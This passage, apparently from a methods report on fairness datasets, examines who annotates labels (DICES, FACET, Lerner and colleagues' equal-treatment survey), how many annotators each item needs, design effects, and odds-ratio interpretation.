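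Researchers may also use a few people's judgments to check a large number of machine-made labels. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label 255,000 steps of reasoning by other models as biased or unbiased, then used the labels to train a system that scores how fair a model's reasoning is. Three of the authors checked the labels by judging 100 steps each. They agreed with one another on 88% of the steps, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs on 75%.

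Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the average kappa was only 0.23 between a human and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.61 between two humans. GPT-4o-mini called 79% of all steps unbiased, so many of its matches could be chance, and 75% agreement is weak evidence that its labels are good. Hall and colleagues point out that kappa can also be low simply because one label is so common, so 0.23 doesn't prove that the labels are poor.

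In the published figures, one pair of authors agreed on 86.05% of steps and another on 91.07%. If each pair had judged the same 100 steps, these percentages would be whole numbers, so the pairs must have compared their answers on some other number of steps.

Another way to get consistent labels is to drop the cases that people can't agree on. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting whether a model gives different advice to, for example, men and women. To test one part of it, they had in-house annotators read three long answers to a question and say which of the last two was closer in meaning to the first. Two people labelled each case, and a third reviewed their disagreements. If the reviewer found mistakes, the process began again. Xu and colleagues discarded cases still unresolved after three rounds.

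Their method matched the human answer on 80% of the 383 cases, compared with 77% for the best existing method. Both figures cover only cases on which people could agree. Leaving out the other cases is defensible when the question is about meaning. In a dataset of fairness judgments, however, it would remove the items on which people hold different views, and the remaining labels would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

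Some dataset builders deliberately recruit annotators in several countries. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) contains 32,000 images for testing whether computer vision systems recognize all kinds of people equally well. Its annotators came from six countries, one for each region the builders wanted to include: the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. The numbers were uneven because annotators in some regions passed the training more often than in others. Using one country per region also limits how well the annotators represent each region, since Kenyans can't represent all of Africa.

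The annotators described how people looked and did not judge fairness. Three of them rated each person's skin tone on a ten-shade scale, because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. Gustafson and colleagues asked each annotator to choose at least two neighboring shades, and they published how often each shade was chosen instead of reporting only the most common one. They did not collect repeated labels for gender presentation or age group, although those also depend on the viewer. A reader who uses this dataset to compare a system's error rates for women and men therefore relies on single judgments about who looks like a woman or a man.

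### When the answers do not come from a survey

For some well-known benchmarks on social bias, the number of annotators matters less than who wrote the questions. BBQ, which Hall and colleagues used as raw material, has about 50,000 questions on 11 kinds of bias, and many of them give too little information to answer. If such a question describes two people and asks which one is lazy, the right response is that nobody can tell, however many annotators are asked. A model that names one of the two people has probably relied on a stereotype.

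Backgrounds still matter because somebody has to decide which stereotypes to test. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets* says that American crowd workers created two other popular benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and that both cover only American groups. When the New Zealand researchers asked GPT-2 how a Māori person earned money, it wrote about selling land to white people, a painful part of the country's history. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still produce sentences like that.

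### Datasets with larger pools

Some datasets were built to study the annotators as well as the items. One of the best documented is DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two parts with different annotators. DICES-990 had 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each person rated some of the 990 conversations, and every conversation received between 60 and 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations.

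Saakyan and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists different figures for DICES-990, with 119 annotators in total and about 52 per conversation. Those figures match neither part of DICES as its builders describe it, before or after they removed unreliable annotators, but may refer to a later, filtered version. Anyone who needs exact numbers should take them from the dataset's own paper and check them against the files.

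| Dataset or check | What people judged | Items | Annotators per item | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand texts | Attitude toward an ethnic group | 285 | 3 | 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Quality of AI tutors' replies | 180 | 3 | 3 |
| Hall and colleagues | Bias in a model's reasoning | 100 per person | up to 3 | 3 |
| Haber and co-workers | Attacks in online comments | 15,000 | 3 | 14 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | 123 |
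| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 990 | 60–70 | 173 |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Toxicity of posts about eight groups | 6,822 | 6 | 828 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of online comments | 107,620 | 5 | 17,280 |

None of these pools judged equal treatment directly.

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers of annotators from 12 groups, formed by combining three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. Equal numbers make the groups easier to compare, but the groups differ in size in the US population, so the view of a simple majority of these annotators is not an estimate of what most Americans think.

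The researchers then removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, which changed the pool from 62 women and 61 men to 57 women and 47 men. All 22 Latino annotators stayed, while six of the 29 Black annotators and five of the 30 white annotators were removed. The exclusions may well have been justified, but a rule against uniform answers could also exclude somebody who sincerely thought every conversation was safe. Readers can see how the exclusions changed the pool because Aroyo and colleagues published the numbers before and after.

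The documentation of DICES-990 is less complete. The pool had 173 annotators, but the published counts by gender add up to 170 and the counts by age to only 117. Anyone comparing older and younger annotators should first find out why 56 people are missing from the age counts.

DICES-350 also shows that labels can depend heavily on who gives them, even when one pool of annotators is large. Safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe.

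### A checklist for readers

Before relying on a dataset's labels, a reader can look for answers to these questions in the paper, its appendices and the data files:

1. What exactly did the annotators judge? A fairness score can rest on labels for tone, meaning or appearance, without anyone having judged whether something was fair.
2. How many people labelled each item, and how many took part in total? If the paper gives only one of these numbers, the files may reveal the other.
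3. How did the researchers find the annotators, and were any of them authors of the paper?
4. Which backgrounds does the paper report, and do they include the people whose judgment the labels are supposed to represent? An unreported background is unknown, and a large pool doesn't make up for it.
5. Whom did the researchers exclude, and which items did they drop? If possible, compare the pool before and after.
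6. Did people or a model produce the labels? For a model's labels, find out how many items people checked, and look for an agreement coefficient as well as a percentage.
7. Did the builders release each annotator's answers? With these, a reader can count the votes again and see which items divided people.
8. Do the numbers add up? Group sizes should sum to the size of the pool, and percentages should be possible given the number of items.

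If details about the annotators are missing, the dataset's builders may still have them and be willing to share them. Without those details, a high score shows only that a model agrees with some unidentified people.

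## Choosing how many annotators to use

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think it unfair to delete only one of the comments about Muslims and Lutherans. A dataset builder who asks three of these adults, chosen at random, gets a majority for "unfair" only 65% of the time. Asking five people raises this to 68%, and asking eleven raises it to 75%. The figures come from the binomial formula, where p is the share of the population who say "unfair" and K is an odd number of annotators:

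P(majority says "unfair") = Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the K annotators say "unfair". With five annotators, the chance of exactly three "unfair" votes is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. The chance of four is 0.259 and the chance of five is 0.078, so the chance that a majority say "unfair" is 0.683.

| Share of the population who say "unfair" | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 11 | K = 25 |
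|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Three annotators are plenty for an item on which 90% of people agree, but on a 55% item the majority vote of 25 annotators is wrong almost a third of the time. Labels for divided items are also hard to reproduce. If two dataset builders each ask five people about an item on which 60% of people agree, their majority labels match only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

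It therefore seems wasteful to use the same number of annotators for every item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more people to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to the rest. But these items are hard to identify in advance. The study's predictions of how much annotators' ratings would vary correlated only moderately with the actual variation, and its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps.

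A builder can instead use the first answers to decide whether an item needs more annotators. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions the option of asking two people and adding a third only if they disagree. This gives the same majority as always asking three, but uses an average of 2.48 labels on the 60% item. However, it records the range of opinion poorly. Two people agree about the 60% item 52% of the time, and the dataset would then show it as unanimous.

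### Simulating a dataset before paying for it

A wrong label on one item matters less if the aim is to learn which of two models is better, because a benchmark averages over many items. But on a fixed budget, every extra annotator per item means fewer items. To find the best balance by experiment, researchers would have to collect the same dataset many times over with different numbers of items and annotators. That would be far too expensive, so they simulate it, in roughly these steps:

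1. Take a real dataset with several labels per item, and fit a statistical distribution that describes how the items differ and how much people disagree about each one.
2. Use the distribution to invent N items and draw K human answers for each. These serve as the gold labels.
3. Draw K answers per item for model A from the same distribution, so that A answers just as people do.
4. Do the same for model B, but distort the distribution by a chosen amount, so that B is worse.
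5. Score both models against the gold labels and record A's lead.
6. Repeat this many times. Then run it again with the two models' answers mixed together, so that neither model is better.

The p-value is the average share of the mixed runs that give A at least as large a lead as the original runs do. Researchers usually call a lead statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Since A is better by design, a higher p-value means the dataset was too small to show that A is better.

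Wein, Homan and colleagues built the original simulator in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (2023), using invented distributions in place of the first step. They simulated 1,000 items with five answers each and found that disagreement over individual items strongly affected the p-value. The choice of scoring measure mattered most when the two models were similar, which is when a researcher most needs a reliable test.

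In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to seven real datasets, six with labels for offensive or abusive language and one with product ratings. They concluded that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common measures, including mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean). With 1,000 items, a comparison by this measure needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 labels.

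The number of labels needed depended heavily on how much the two models differed. The simulator shifted B's average answer to each item by a random amount up to a set limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the toxicity dataset of Kumar and colleagues, 500 labels were enough at a limit of 0.2, but it took 2,000 at 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.05. The other six datasets needed between 4,000 and 100,000 labels at the 0.1 limit. No single number of annotators can be right for every benchmark, because a number that easily separates a good model from a bad one may be far too small to separate two good models.

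In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulator to labels that fall into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between 1 and 500 annotators per item. Their result was more encouraging, as 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset, nearly always with more than 10 annotators per item.

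The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result, and the number of annotators per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Total variation compares the share of each answer, for example 70% "toxic" from the model with 80% from people. For these results, B's answers combined the human distribution, weighted 70%, with random noise, weighted 30%.

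| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: K | Total variation: labels | Total variation: K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

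Pandita and colleagues point out that the usual three to five labels per item come from research on training models, not on evaluating them. Two of Pandita's co-authors, Korn and Welty, say that researchers often need more than 10 annotators per item to capture the range of human opinion.

With 120 annotators per item, however, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments, and with 240 annotators, 250 labels cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because it draws them all from one distribution and makes B worse by the same process on every item. A real model might treat religions alike but not the sexes, and a benchmark of eight comment pairs could easily miss that. The table also gives the numbers of annotators that produced the lowest p-values, so a smaller panel with more items might have passed the test too.

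### Why accuracy favors more items

For most of the datasets in the table, the best number of annotators for accuracy was one or two. For example, 80% of people might call an item unfair, while model A says "unfair" 80% of the time and model B says it 60% of the time. If one person and each model answer once, A matches the person 68% of the time and B 56%. If a hundred people answer and each model answers a hundred times, the majority answer is almost always "unfair" for all three, so both models are correct and A's lead disappears. Pandita and colleagues give this as the reason that B catches up when K rises. The number of items also falls as K rises, which makes the scores less stable.

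Dorner and Hardt proved a more general result for questions with two possible answers. If the budget is large enough, the best way to find the more accurate of two models is to collect one label per item. They define the correct answer as the one that most of the crowd-worker population would give.

Suppose that, for each item, 60% of the annotator population would give the correct label, and that model A is truly 5 percentage points more accurate than model B. With one label per item, the labels are correct 60% of the time, so A's expected lead shrinks to (0.6 − 0.4) × 5 = 1 point. The majority of five labels is correct 68.3% of the time, which gives an expected lead of (0.683 − 0.317) × 5 = 1.83 points. But for the same total number of labels, collecting five per item leaves a fifth as many items, so the random error in the lead grows by a factor of about √5, or 2.24. Because the error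 grows more than the lead, the builder is more likely to pick the wrong model with five labels per item than with one.

The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer, including small budgets, and one label per item always came out best. They list several exceptions. One label per item may be the wrong choice if:

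- the builder wants to know how accurate a model is, rather than which model is better. In the example above, a perfect model would score only about 60% against single labels.
- new items are expensive. Comments are cheap to collect, but a carefully written pair that differs only in the religion it mentions may cost more than several labels.
- the worse model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, for example because its developers trained it on some of the test labels.

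They also recommend starting with a small sample and collecting several labels per item, to find out where annotators disagree and whether to change the instructions or the annotator pool.

The theorem's main limitation for fairness labels is its definition of "correct". It treats the 40% who disagree with the majority as noise to average away, which is reasonable if the dataset is only meant to record the majority view. A builder who wants to know how many people disagree, and whether a model reflects that, needs a different measure.

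### Why the range of opinion takes more people

Suppose two models estimate the share of people who call the same item unfair, and the true share is 80%. One model estimates 80%, which is correct, and the other estimates 100%, which is 20 points too high. If a researcher has only one annotator's answer, the measured share is either 100% or 0%.

If the annotator says "unfair", the exact model appears to be off by 20 points, and otherwise by 80. Its average error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points. The overconfident model appears to be off by 0 or 100 points, and its average error is 20, so the worse model scores better. Adding more items of this kind only makes the wrong result more certain, because each item still compares a share with a single answer.

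Adding annotators lowers the exact model's average error to 13 points with five people and about 3 with a hundred, while the overconfident model's error stays at 20. With five annotators, even a perfect estimate still appears to be off by 13 points on average, which can hide smaller differences between models.

The advantage of larger panels thus depends partly on the measure. Squared error ranks these two models correctly even with one label per item, giving the exact model 0.16 and the overconfident one 0.20. But finding what share of people would call a particular comment pair unfair takes many answers about that pair. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) estimate in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that 20 annotators per item are enough for the related task of measuring polarisation.

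In both simulation studies, the models also answered K times per item. Some of the benefit of a higher K therefore comes from measuring the models more precisely, which a researcher can do cheaply by running them again. The simulations don't show how much of the benefit would remain if only the number of human answers changed.

### Why the size of the pool matters separately

The calculations so far treat answers to different items as unrelated. In practice, most annotators label many items. An unusually strict annotator's strictness affects every label they give, and having that person label more items doesn't cancel it out.

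In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by resampling real labels. Everyone in the DICES-350 pool had rated every conversation, so the researchers could simulate new datasets either by drawing a new group of annotators for each conversation or by using one group for all of them. Using one group meant that a strict annotator stayed strict throughout the dataset.

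With 5,000 labels and 40 annotators per conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 for fresh groups and 0.045 for a single group, which was only just significant. When the researchers made the two models more alike, by randomly changing 20% of B's answers instead of 30%, fresh groups needed 25,000 labels to reach significance. With a single group, accuracy didn't reach significance even at 50,000 labels, the most they tried. A builder who ignored the repeated annotators would have expected 25,000 to be enough.

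The toxicity data is structured differently because the same few people labelled each whole batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues ignored the batches, 500 labels were enough for accuracy. When they resampled whole batches with their annotators, they needed 2,500. They tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. One annotator per comment was best for accuracy in both cases.

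Survey statisticians have a simple formula for this loss of information, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of labels each person gives, and r is the correlation between labels from the same person. If each person labels 20 items and r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A thousand labels from 50 people then carry about as much information as 208 labels from 208 different people. The r of 0.2 is assumed, so the similarity between this design effect and the fivefold rise in the toxicity data does not confirm either number.

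The next table applies the formula to a dataset of 1,000 items with five annotators per item. All four plans require 5,000 paid labels and have the same K.

| People in the pool | Labels per person | Equivalent independent labels if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 25 | 98 |
| 50 | 100 | 240 | 840 |
| 250 | 20 | 1,042 | 2,564 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A paper that reports "five annotators per item" could be describing any of these rows. The formula also shows that the benefit of extra labels from one person shrinks quickly. When r is 0.2, a person's first 20 labels are equivalent to about four independent ones, and the total can never exceed five, however many more labels that person adds.

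The formula applies to averages over the whole dataset, such as the share of labels that are "unfair". A comparison of two models may lose less precision, because a strict annotator tends to move both models' scores in the same direction. The formula also assumes that everyone gives the same number of labels. On crowdsourcing sites, a few people often give many of the labels, which makes the loss of precision larger.

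Using more people means recruiting and training more of them, and if someone labels only one item, the builder can't tell carelessness from an unusual opinion. A limit of perhaps 10 to 20 items per person is a reasonable compromise when the task needs little training. When the task needs a lot of training, as it did for the legal experts who labelled unfair contract terms, a small pool may be unavoidable, and the builder should then report how much the experts differ from one another.

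Readers can check for these effects only if the builder publishes an anonymous code for each annotator and each batch. *Who and What?* (2026) notes that none of the datasets it examined includes batch codes, and that other people may not be able to reconstruct the batches.

### A contrary finding from translation

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rating per item, which seems to contradict the advice to use more than 10. They asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations of 181 English documents. Seven translators worked on the German translations and six on the Chinese, and three rated each translation.

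The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. They measured how often a second study ranked the translation systems in the same order as the first, counting only differences that were significant in the first study. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

The two recommendations address different questions. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average quality, so they didn't need to know how raters disagreed about any one translation. For that purpose, rating an extra document was more useful than getting a second rating of the same one, just as labelling an extra item is more useful than adding a second label when researchers compare models by accuracy. Their raters were also professionals who do this work regularly under detailed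 guidelines. These raters still differed in strictness, but members of the public judging what a moderator owes to two religions have no such shared training. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit untrained raters or very different tasks. They compared only one rating with two, so their data can't show the effect of 10 or 20.

They also found that rankings were much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of reproducing the ranking, compared with assigning translations to raters at random. When one person rates every version, a strict rater lowers all the systems' scores and gives none of them an advantage. This result is directly useful for studies in which people rate models' answers for fairness. When researchers instead score models against a fixed set of gold labels, every model is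 already compared with the same annotators' judgments.

### What the simulations assume about the population

All of these estimates describe what would happen if a builder drew more people from the same source. Homan and colleagues state that their test covers only random sampling error and doesn't detect an unrepresentative sample. Dorner and Hardt avoid the problem by defining the correct answer as the majority view of crowd workers, but this helps little if a builder wants to know what all adults think.

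Resampling has the same limitation, because every simulated group for DICES-350 consists of copies of the same 123 Americans, and no number of repetitions can show how anyone else would have answered. For the toxicity data, a simulated panel of 20 repeats the answers of the five or so people who labelled the batch. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect substitute for collecting more labels. They didn't check the predictions in the earlier study, *Forest vs Tree*, against newly collected data either, because they couldn't afford to.

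The simulated models are artificial too. Model B makes random errors on every kind of item, but an unfair model's errors probably follow a pattern. It might match people's judgements on most comments and make errors only on those about Muslims. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items mention Muslims, only those 50 provide evidence about that fault. A builder who wants to detect such faults should calculate the budget for each group separately.

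None of the datasets behind these simulations records judgments of equal treatment, so the simulations' exact numbers may not carry over. A builder can get better numbers from a pilot study, for example by asking 20 people from the target population about each of 50 comment pairs, which would require 1,000 labels. The pilot would show how evenly opinion divides on each pair and, if each person judges several pairs, how strongly one person's answers are correlated. The builder could then run the simulator, which Korn and Welty say is publicly available, on those answers. Fifty pairs are too few to settle the shape of the distribution, so it would be wise to try several plausible distributions and plan for the largest budget any of them requires.

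## A worked case of 1,000 annotators judging equal treatment

The comments about Muslims and Lutherans come from a dataset that Lerner and colleagues built to fix the faults of an earlier one. Annotators for the new dataset judged equal treatment directly, and the researchers published enough detail to let readers check most of the choices made in building it.

### The earlier dataset

Dorner and colleagues took real online comments that mentioned a group, such as women, Black people or Christians, and used software to rewrite each comment to mention a different group. One method swapped words from a list, another used a model trained to replace references to groups, and a third used the language model GPT-3 to write a new version. This produced 100,000 pairs for training. Some were useless, because swapping words could, for example, turn the White House into the "black house".

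Labelling every pair would have cost too much, so Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier in six rounds. In each round they picked the 1,000 pairs for which its predictions were least certain and bought one label for each. After discarding failed answers, they had 5,490 labelled pairs. They also collected five labels for each of the 500 test pairs and nine for each of another 720.

Lerner and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, which can't be measured with only one label per pair. The earlier dataset had two other drawbacks for their purpose. Annotators could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few people may have supplied most of the labels. For all but the 720 pairs, annotators guessed what the average American would think instead of giving their own opinion.

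The entry test may also have narrowed the range of views. After a pilot study attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, Dorner and colleagues admitted only workers who gave the expected answer to nine out of ten practice pairs. At least eight of ten other workers had already given that answer. But someone who opposes all moderation, and therefore wants every pair treated alike, could fail the test even if they understood the task.

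### The new survey

Lerner and colleagues removed low-quality pairs from the old dataset and kept the 1,500 on which annotators had disagreed most. They measured disagreement with a quantity called unalikeability:

u = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose answer i, and u is the chance that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, differ. For the ten hypothetical annotators who split six, two, one and one, u is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.58. The median for personal opinions in the new dataset was almost the same, at 0.558. In the old dataset it was 0.198, the value when eight of nine people agree.

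The choice of pairs may not explain the whole increase. A pair with one label always has a u of 0, so the old data could show disagreement only on pairs with several labels. Dorner and colleagues report about 1,700 such pairs, and 1,500 is most of them. Lerner and colleagues also simplified the wording of the answers, which seemed to have confused people, and mostly did not use an entry test. The new annotators may therefore have held more varied views, or some may have been less careful.

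The survey used 500 annotators from Mechanical Turk and 500 from Prolific, a similar site. Each person judged 20 pairs, with equal numbers about gender, race, religion and a mixture of these, and gave both their own opinion and a guess at the average American's. This produced 20,000 answers to each question, or about 13 per pair, with at least 10 for every pair. The survey cost about $4,000, or 20 cents each time someone judged a pair. Because of the limit of 20 pairs, nobody supplied more than a thousandth of the labels.

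The researchers accepted only 140 of the first 500 Mechanical Turk submissions, which arrived within four hours. They then added a two-question entry test, which raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 65%, but the next 203 submissions took about three weeks to arrive. They dropped the test to save time, and quality fell again. From then on they used attention checks, completion times and written explanations to decide which answers to keep. A dataset builder who needs 500 annotators may therefore have to screen well over a thousand submissions.

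Lerner and colleagues merged their Mechanical Turk and Prolific annotators, saying the demographics were "very similar", but in their appendix they call several of the distributions "quite different". Republicans were 25% of the Mechanical Turk annotators and 16% of those from Prolific. Merging them is still reasonable for comparing groups, but the combined pool represents American adults poorly, since 53% were Democrats, 21% were Republicans, and 61% had at least a bachelor's degree.

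### What an odds ratio measures

Lerner and colleagues report the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. If four out of ten annotators answer "not unfair", the odds are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, illustrate the mistake with a trial in which some people with a fever were offered a subsidy for a malaria test. Of these, 73.8% took a test, compared with 51% of the others. The subsidy group was 1.45 times as likely to be tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7. The two measures are close when an outcome is rare, below about 10%, and diverge as it becomes more common.

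Annotators often answered "not unfair", which means they accepted unequal treatment. Those with only a high-school education had 0.79 times the odds of graduates of giving this answer. Suppose 44% of graduates gave it, the rate among most of the Mechanical Turk annotators. Their odds would be 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.786, and the high-school group's would be 0.79 × 0.786 = 0.621, which converts to a share of 0.621 / 1.621, or 38%. The high-school group would therefore be about six percentage points, or 13%, less likely to accept unequal treatment, even though its odds are 21% lower.

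### Which annotators accepted unequal treatment

The regression included all six traits at once, so each ratio compares people who are alike on the other five. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the group was less willing than the reference group to accept unequal treatment. The percentages show what each ratio would mean if the reference group accepted unequal treatment 44% of the time when answering for itself and 37% when answering for the average American. These are again the rates for most of the Mechanical Turk annotators.

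| Group (reference group) | Own opinion: odds ratio | 44% becomes | Average American: odds ratio | 37% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | 1.01 | 44% | 0.97 | 36% |
| White (non-White) | 0.94 | 42% | 0.91 | 35% |
| 38 and over (under 38) | 0.85 | 40% | 1.27 | 43% |
| Independent (Democrat) | 0.81 | 39% | 0.68 | 29% |
| Republican (Democrat) | 1.10 | 46% | 1.13 | 40% |
| High school (bachelor's or more) | 0.79 | 38% | 0.72 | 30% |
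| No high school (bachelor's or more) | 0.56 | 31% | 0.46 | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ (others) | 0.94 | 42% | 1.25 | 42% |

For personal opinions, the differences by age and education were statistically significant, as was the difference between independents and Democrats. For guesses about the average American, every difference except the one between men and women was significant. The p-values are corrected for the number of comparisons.

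Education shows the most consistent pattern, because people with less schooling were more likely both to want equal treatment and to expect the average American to want it. But only seven annotators (0.7%) had not finished high school, so the lowest ratios in the table are based on very few people. Politically, independents favored equal treatment more than either party's supporters did, and Republicans' own opinions did not differ significantly from Democrats'.

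Lerner and colleagues' text contradicts their table on age. According to the table, annotators aged 38 and over were more likely than younger ones to want equal treatment, and less likely to think that the average American wants it. The text reports the reverse of both. The labels are public, so readers can count them to check which version is right. Until someone does, it is safest to conclude only that the two age groups differed.

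The merged "not unfair" answer doesn't record which comment people were readier to delete, or why, so the results on education don't show whether graduates are more or less prejudiced than non-graduates. For example, Dorner and colleagues found that annotators often rejected equal treatment for pairs such as the same remark addressed to "you boys" and to "you Hindus", because naming the religion can sound like mockery.

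The subject of the comments affected judgments at least as much as most of the annotators' traits did. The odds of an annotator accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when a pair differed by gender as when it differed by race. If annotators accepted unequal treatment for 44% of race pairs, they would accept it for 35% of gender pairs. Their personal judgments were nearly the same for religion pairs as for race pairs. A dataset with many gender pairs would therefore seem to show more support for equal treatment than one about race, even if the same people labelled both.

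The ratios apply to contested cases, because Lerner and colleagues chose pairs that had already divided people. On the 720 pairs in the earlier dataset, about 85% of individual answers favored equal treatment, which leaves less room for groups to differ.

### Twenty labels from each person

Each annotator supplied 20 labels, and a regression needs to account for that. According to their appendix, Lerner and colleagues used a standard logistic regression in the statistics program R, with the six traits as its only inputs. The model has no term for the individual annotator, so it treats the 20,000 labels as if they came from 20,000 people.

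Labels from the same annotator were not independent. Lerner and colleagues found that 8.5% of annotators, or about 85 people, wanted every pair treated alike, often because they opposed moderation in general. If each answer were an independent draw with a 56% chance of "unfair", only about one annotator in 100,000 would answer "unfair" 20 times in a row.

Ignoring the correlation between one person's labels makes p-values too small and false positives more likely. *How is missing data handled in cluster randomized controlled trials?* (2025) gives the same warning about medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains that standard errors grow by roughly the square root of the design effect. With 20 labels per person, they should be 1.4 times as large (√1.95) if the correlation is 0.05, and 2.2 times as large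 (√4.8) if it is 0.2.

The larger effects would probably remain significant after this adjustment. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the difference in the high-school group's own opinions at about eight standard errors from zero, and at more than three after dividing by 2.2. The age effect falls from between five and six standard errors to about 2.6, which is borderline after the correction for multiple comparisons. The effect of race on guesses about the average American falls from just under three to about 1.3, which is not significant. The seven people without a high-school education gave 140 labels between them, equivalent to about 29 independent labels at a correlation of 0.2.

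These correlations are assumptions, but anyone can estimate the real one from the public data. Another option is to refit the regression as a multilevel model, which gives each annotator a separate baseline. The odds ratios might change little, but their p-values could change a lot. This problem affects the comparison between gender and race pairs less, because everyone judged equal numbers of both and a strict annotator was strict about both.

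### Models trained on one group's labels

Dorner and colleagues wanted fairness labels so they could make a toxicity filter more even-handed. They use the labels to train a first model to recognize which pairs of comments deserve similar treatment. They then train the filter on those pairs and penalize it whenever it scores the two comments differently. If the first model reflects one group's views, the filter may reflect them too.

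Lerner and colleagues trained separate models on the labels of different groups to test whether it matters whose labels the first model learns from. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is far weaker than current ones. Models trained only on the new survey had a balanced accuracy of around 50%, no better than guessing, apparently because the contested pairs were too hard to predict. The researchers therefore added the remaining pairs from the old dataset.

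This solved the technical problem but changed what the models predict. Most of the old pairs had only guesses about the average American, so Lerner and colleagues trained every model on guesses, including those from the new survey. The old data also didn't record education or LGBTQ+ identity, so they could compare models only by gender, race, age and politics.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of the models for race, averaged over 20 random divisions of the data into training and test sets.

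| Model trained on labels from | Tested on non-White annotators | Tested on White annotators | Tested on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White annotators | 55.6% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| White annotators | 58.4% | 66.5% | 64.2% |
| Everyone | 57.4% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

The model trained on White annotators' labels predicted both White and non-White annotators' labels better than the model trained on non-White annotators' labels. Of the nine groups that Lerner and colleagues tested, only White, under-38 and Republican annotators got the best predictions from their own group's model, and for Republicans the margin was 0.1 points.

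Every model in the table scored higher on White annotators' labels than on non-White annotators' labels. A developer who reported only the 62.4% for the model trained on all annotators' labels would hide a seven-point gap between the two groups.

These results don't show that non-White annotators' labels are worse for training models. White annotators made up two-thirds of the combined pool, and Lerner and colleagues did not equalize the amounts of training data, so the model trained on White annotators' labels probably had more to learn from. They also adjusted each model's cut-off for "unfair" to each group they tested it on, which may have hidden some differences between models. The 20 divisions reuse the same people, so the published margins of error don't show how much the scores would change with new annotators.

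Training a model on annotators' guesses about the average American creates a further problem, because giving a group more influence over the model doesn't necessarily give its own opinions more influence. If the table of odds ratios is right about age, older annotators favored equal treatment more than younger ones did, but gave lower guesses of how much the average American favors it. A model trained on older annotators' guesses could then produce judgments less favorable to equal treatment than one trained on younger annotators' guesses, despite the older group's own stronger support.

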